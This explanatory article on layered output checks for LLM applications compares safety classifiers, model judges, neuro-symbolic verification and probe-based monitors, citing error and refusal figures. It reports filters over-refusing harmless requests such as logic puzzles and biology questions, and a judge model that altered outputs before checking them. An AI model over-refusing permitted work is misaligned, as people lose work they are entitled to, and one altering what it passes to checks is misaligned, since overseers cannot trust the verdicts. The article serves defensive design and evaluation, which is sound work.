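| MD-Judge | Toxicity and demeaning portrayals 75.1% |

Much of the gap comes from different definitions of harm. The four filters were not designed to detect copyright violations or private information, so more than two thirds of Llama Guard's verdicts fall outside their scope. MD-Judge's verdicts are stronger evidence of a weakness in the filters, because three of the four are supposed to detect hateful or toxic text.

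These disagreements don't show which system is right. The two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of those that the newer classifiers flagged, although the sample deliberately included many disputed cases. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the classifiers, which were built to assess chatbot conversations but here received isolated sentences from web pages. Stranisci and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, which increased its total. A developer choosing between such systems needs drafts from the actual application that people have labelled according to its policy.

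### Dividing the work between code and a model

Many instructions combine requirements that code can test with others that depend on meaning. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, describe a checker called NSVIF that separates them. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with explicit logic. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the requirements in the instruction and writes a logical formula for how they combine, such as "A and (B or C)".
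2. The model decides which requirements code can test, such as a word count, and which depend on meaning, such as tone.
3. It writes a short program for each requirement of the first kind and a question for a model judge for each of the second.
4. Software runs the programs and questions, and a logic solver works out whether the output satisfies the whole formula.

The researchers tested the method on 820 outputs, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. The table shows the errors when GPT-4.1 did all the language-model work.

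| Method | Bad outputs accepted (of 429) | Good outputs rejected (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 | 2 |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 41 | 173 |
| Judge that debates in three roles | 117 | 60 |
| Separate requirements, a model judges each | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF (separate requirements, code where possible) | 23 | 18 |

The plain judge accepted nearly everything, including 81% of the bad outputs. Its approval raises the odds that an output is good by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with about 18 for NSVIF. Much of the improvement came from separating the requirements, and the rest came from testing some of them with code. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words.

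The test favours code because only two of its ten kinds of requirement, topic and tone, needed a model. The other eight covered things like length and keywords. Code would be much less useful if the clinic wanted to check whether a message contained medical advice.

All 23 of NSVIF's false accepts happened because GPT-4.1 changed the output while passing it to a checker, and the changed version met the requirements. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary software pass the original text. If the rules are the same for every request, as they are at the clinic, the developer can also write the programs once and test them, instead of having a model write new ones each time.

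With the small model GPT-4o mini, NSVIF did worse than the plain judge on the researchers' main score. The model misclassified requirements in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". As a result, NSVIF rejected about three quarters of the good outputs. However, 77% of the outputs it accepted were good, compared with 51% for the plain judge. In a regeneration loop, this version would cause many more retries and fallbacks, but a smaller share of the released text would be bad.

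NSVIF also reports which requirement failed. Su and colleagues used these reports in re-asks for nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow, and all nine outputs passed in fewer than five rounds. When they told the model only that its output had failed, three of the nine still hadn't passed after 15 rounds. The sample is tiny, and they used NSVIF itself to judge whether the outputs passed.

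### What developers report about their classifiers

Developers often summarise detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both are 80%, F1 is 80. The table shows results on two public test sets, one that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a set of messages that users sent to a chatbot. The Qwen Team measured the scores in the first four rows, and OpenAI measured those in the last two.

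| Classifier or judge | OpenAI's 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.5 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model | 82.9 | 79.9 |

Small differences between the two teams' results mean little, because the teams used different policies and prompts, and the policy greatly affects the scores. Loose mode beat strict mode by about 14 points on ToxicChat, but strict mode beat loose mode by 91.4 to 76.0 on another dataset, Aegis. The people who labelled the two datasets evidently had different standards for what counts as unsafe.

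The Qwen Team calculated Qwen3Guard's averages using the better mode for each test, which a developer can't do with live traffic. On English prompts, this gave the 8-billion-parameter model an average of 90.0. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard's lead is more reliable on model responses, which a regeneration loop checks. On these, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 83.7, or 83.6 in strict mode alone, compared with 79.9 for the best competitor and 70.7 for Llama Guard 3.

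In a harder test, OpenAI had its judges apply several policies to each text at once. A result counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, GPT-5 on 43.2%, and a judge that OpenAI uses internally on 52.2%. A judge that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about 47% if its errors were independent, so most individual verdicts could still have been right.

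OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform these judges. Its judges are also slow and use a lot of computing power. The company therefore uses small classifiers to select what its internal judge examines, and sometimes lets the judge finish after the user has seen the reply.

Such checks have become much cheaper, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show. These classifiers are meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

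*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. As a model writes, it calculates many internal numbers for each token. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a harm score. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the response together with the user's messages. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the response.

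| System | Added compute (earlier design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output (earlier design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% and reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the earlier design in the table, the drop is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic describes the refused queries as harmless, but the paper counts every flagged query, so some of the refusals may have been correct. Attempts to defeat the final system succeeded less often than with earlier versions, but no classifier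 stops every attempt.

Both Qwen3Guard and Anthropic's system can check text while the model writes it. Qwen3Guard's streaming version labels each token as it appears, and its developers report a modest loss of accuracy compared with reading the whole text. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a text as unsafe in its streaming tests if the classifier raises an alarm at any point, so long answers have more chances of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks and a 0.1% false-alarm rate for each, about 2% of harmless answers would fail. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so one unusual token doesn't block an answer.

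### Harmless text that classifiers block

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for particular subjects. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in invented documents such as shipping records and hotel letters. Anthropic's content filter stopped 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts. The model answered 14 of the remaining 15 and did very well on them.

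The filter blocked the puzzles before the model wrote anything. Regeneration can't help in such a case because there is no draft to improve. Rewording the puzzle or switching models may help. Claude Opus 5's filter blocked all 120 puzzles in formal notation but let through many written in prose, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600. Eisner doesn't identify what in the puzzles triggered the filter.

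Blocked requests can also distort an evaluation. Fable 5.1 scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for recovering facts on each puzzle it answered, but its average over all 600 puzzles was 0.023. A developer who counts blocked requests as wrong answers could replace a good model when the filter caused the low score.

Some over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The software sent blocked questions to the less capable Claude Opus 5, so most users still received an answer instead of a refusal.

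Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, as well as very low-risk questions that Anthropic includes as a "safety margin". The company says it checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses.

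Users can work around a false reject more easily if they know about it. Anthropic initially hid another Fable 5 safeguard, which restricts help with developing advanced language models. It expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

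### How the methods compare

| Method | What it detects or prevents | Repeatability | Cost | Explainability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Excess length, repetition, listed terms, mismatches with a record | Same verdict every time | Usually under a millisecond | Shows the exact rule and match | Accepts harmful text with no listed term |
| Constrained decoding (blocking rule-breaking tokens) | Wrong format, forbidden values | Enforces the same rule every time | One draft, usually with little delay | The grammar shows what is allowed | Valid form with false content |
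| Safety classifier | Kinds of harm in its training examples | Nearly always the same, except for borderline scores | From about 1% extra compute to a second model | A score and perhaps a category | Blocks harmless text on a sensitive subject |
| Model judge | Problems that its criteria and information cover | Can change between runs | At least one model call per draft | Gives reasons, which may be wrong | Accepts plausible text that breaks a requirement |
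| Human review | Errors of meaning, fact and context | Varies between reviewers | Minutes of skilled work | Reviewers can explain and discuss their decisions | Overlooks errors and covers only a small share of text |

### Combining layers

These methods fail in different ways, so combining several can often work better than using the best one alone. Running them in sequence can also save money. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic, so the two together cost about 43% as much as using the second for everything. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developer can set the first classifier's threshold low.

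The strongest classifier isn't necessarily the best second layer. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 test conversations. The two classifiers tended to give high scores to the same conversations, while the probe's scores differed more from theirs. Combining the probe with one classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers and required less compute. All three were trained on similar data, so the benefit probably came from the probe's access to the model's internal numbers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test conversations, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the classifier.

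The rule for combining verdicts also affects how many good drafts are rejected. If the verdicts are averaged, one layer can outweigh another's false alarm. In the clinic's loop, a draft fails if any check fails, so false rejects accumulate. Three independent layers that each reject 2% of good drafts would together reject almost 6%. Regeneration can replace most of these drafts, unless every draft on the subject triggers the same false alarm.

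Layers can also share a tendency to reject harmless text. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the C4 word list and all three newer classifiers flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. The comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged.

| Classifier | Transgender mentions flagged | Cisgender mentions flagged |
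|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% |

Suppose the clinic answers questions about transgender health care and runs both a word list and one of these classifiers. The classifier can't restore replies that the word list rejects, and it may reject others. Regeneration would rarely help, because every new draft would contain the terms the patient asked about.

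Shared blind spots for harmful or false text are harder to notice because no check reports a failure. A word list, a safety classifier and a judge that reads only the draft would all accept Maria's reminder with the wrong date, since none of them has the booking. Three approvals would look like strong evidence but would not show that the date was right, so one layer with access to the booking would be more useful here than several without it.

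A layer also protects only the text it checks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, so they could not stop anything in those conversations, however accurate they were. The clinic's software should therefore record which checks ran on each draft and treat a missing verdict as a failure.
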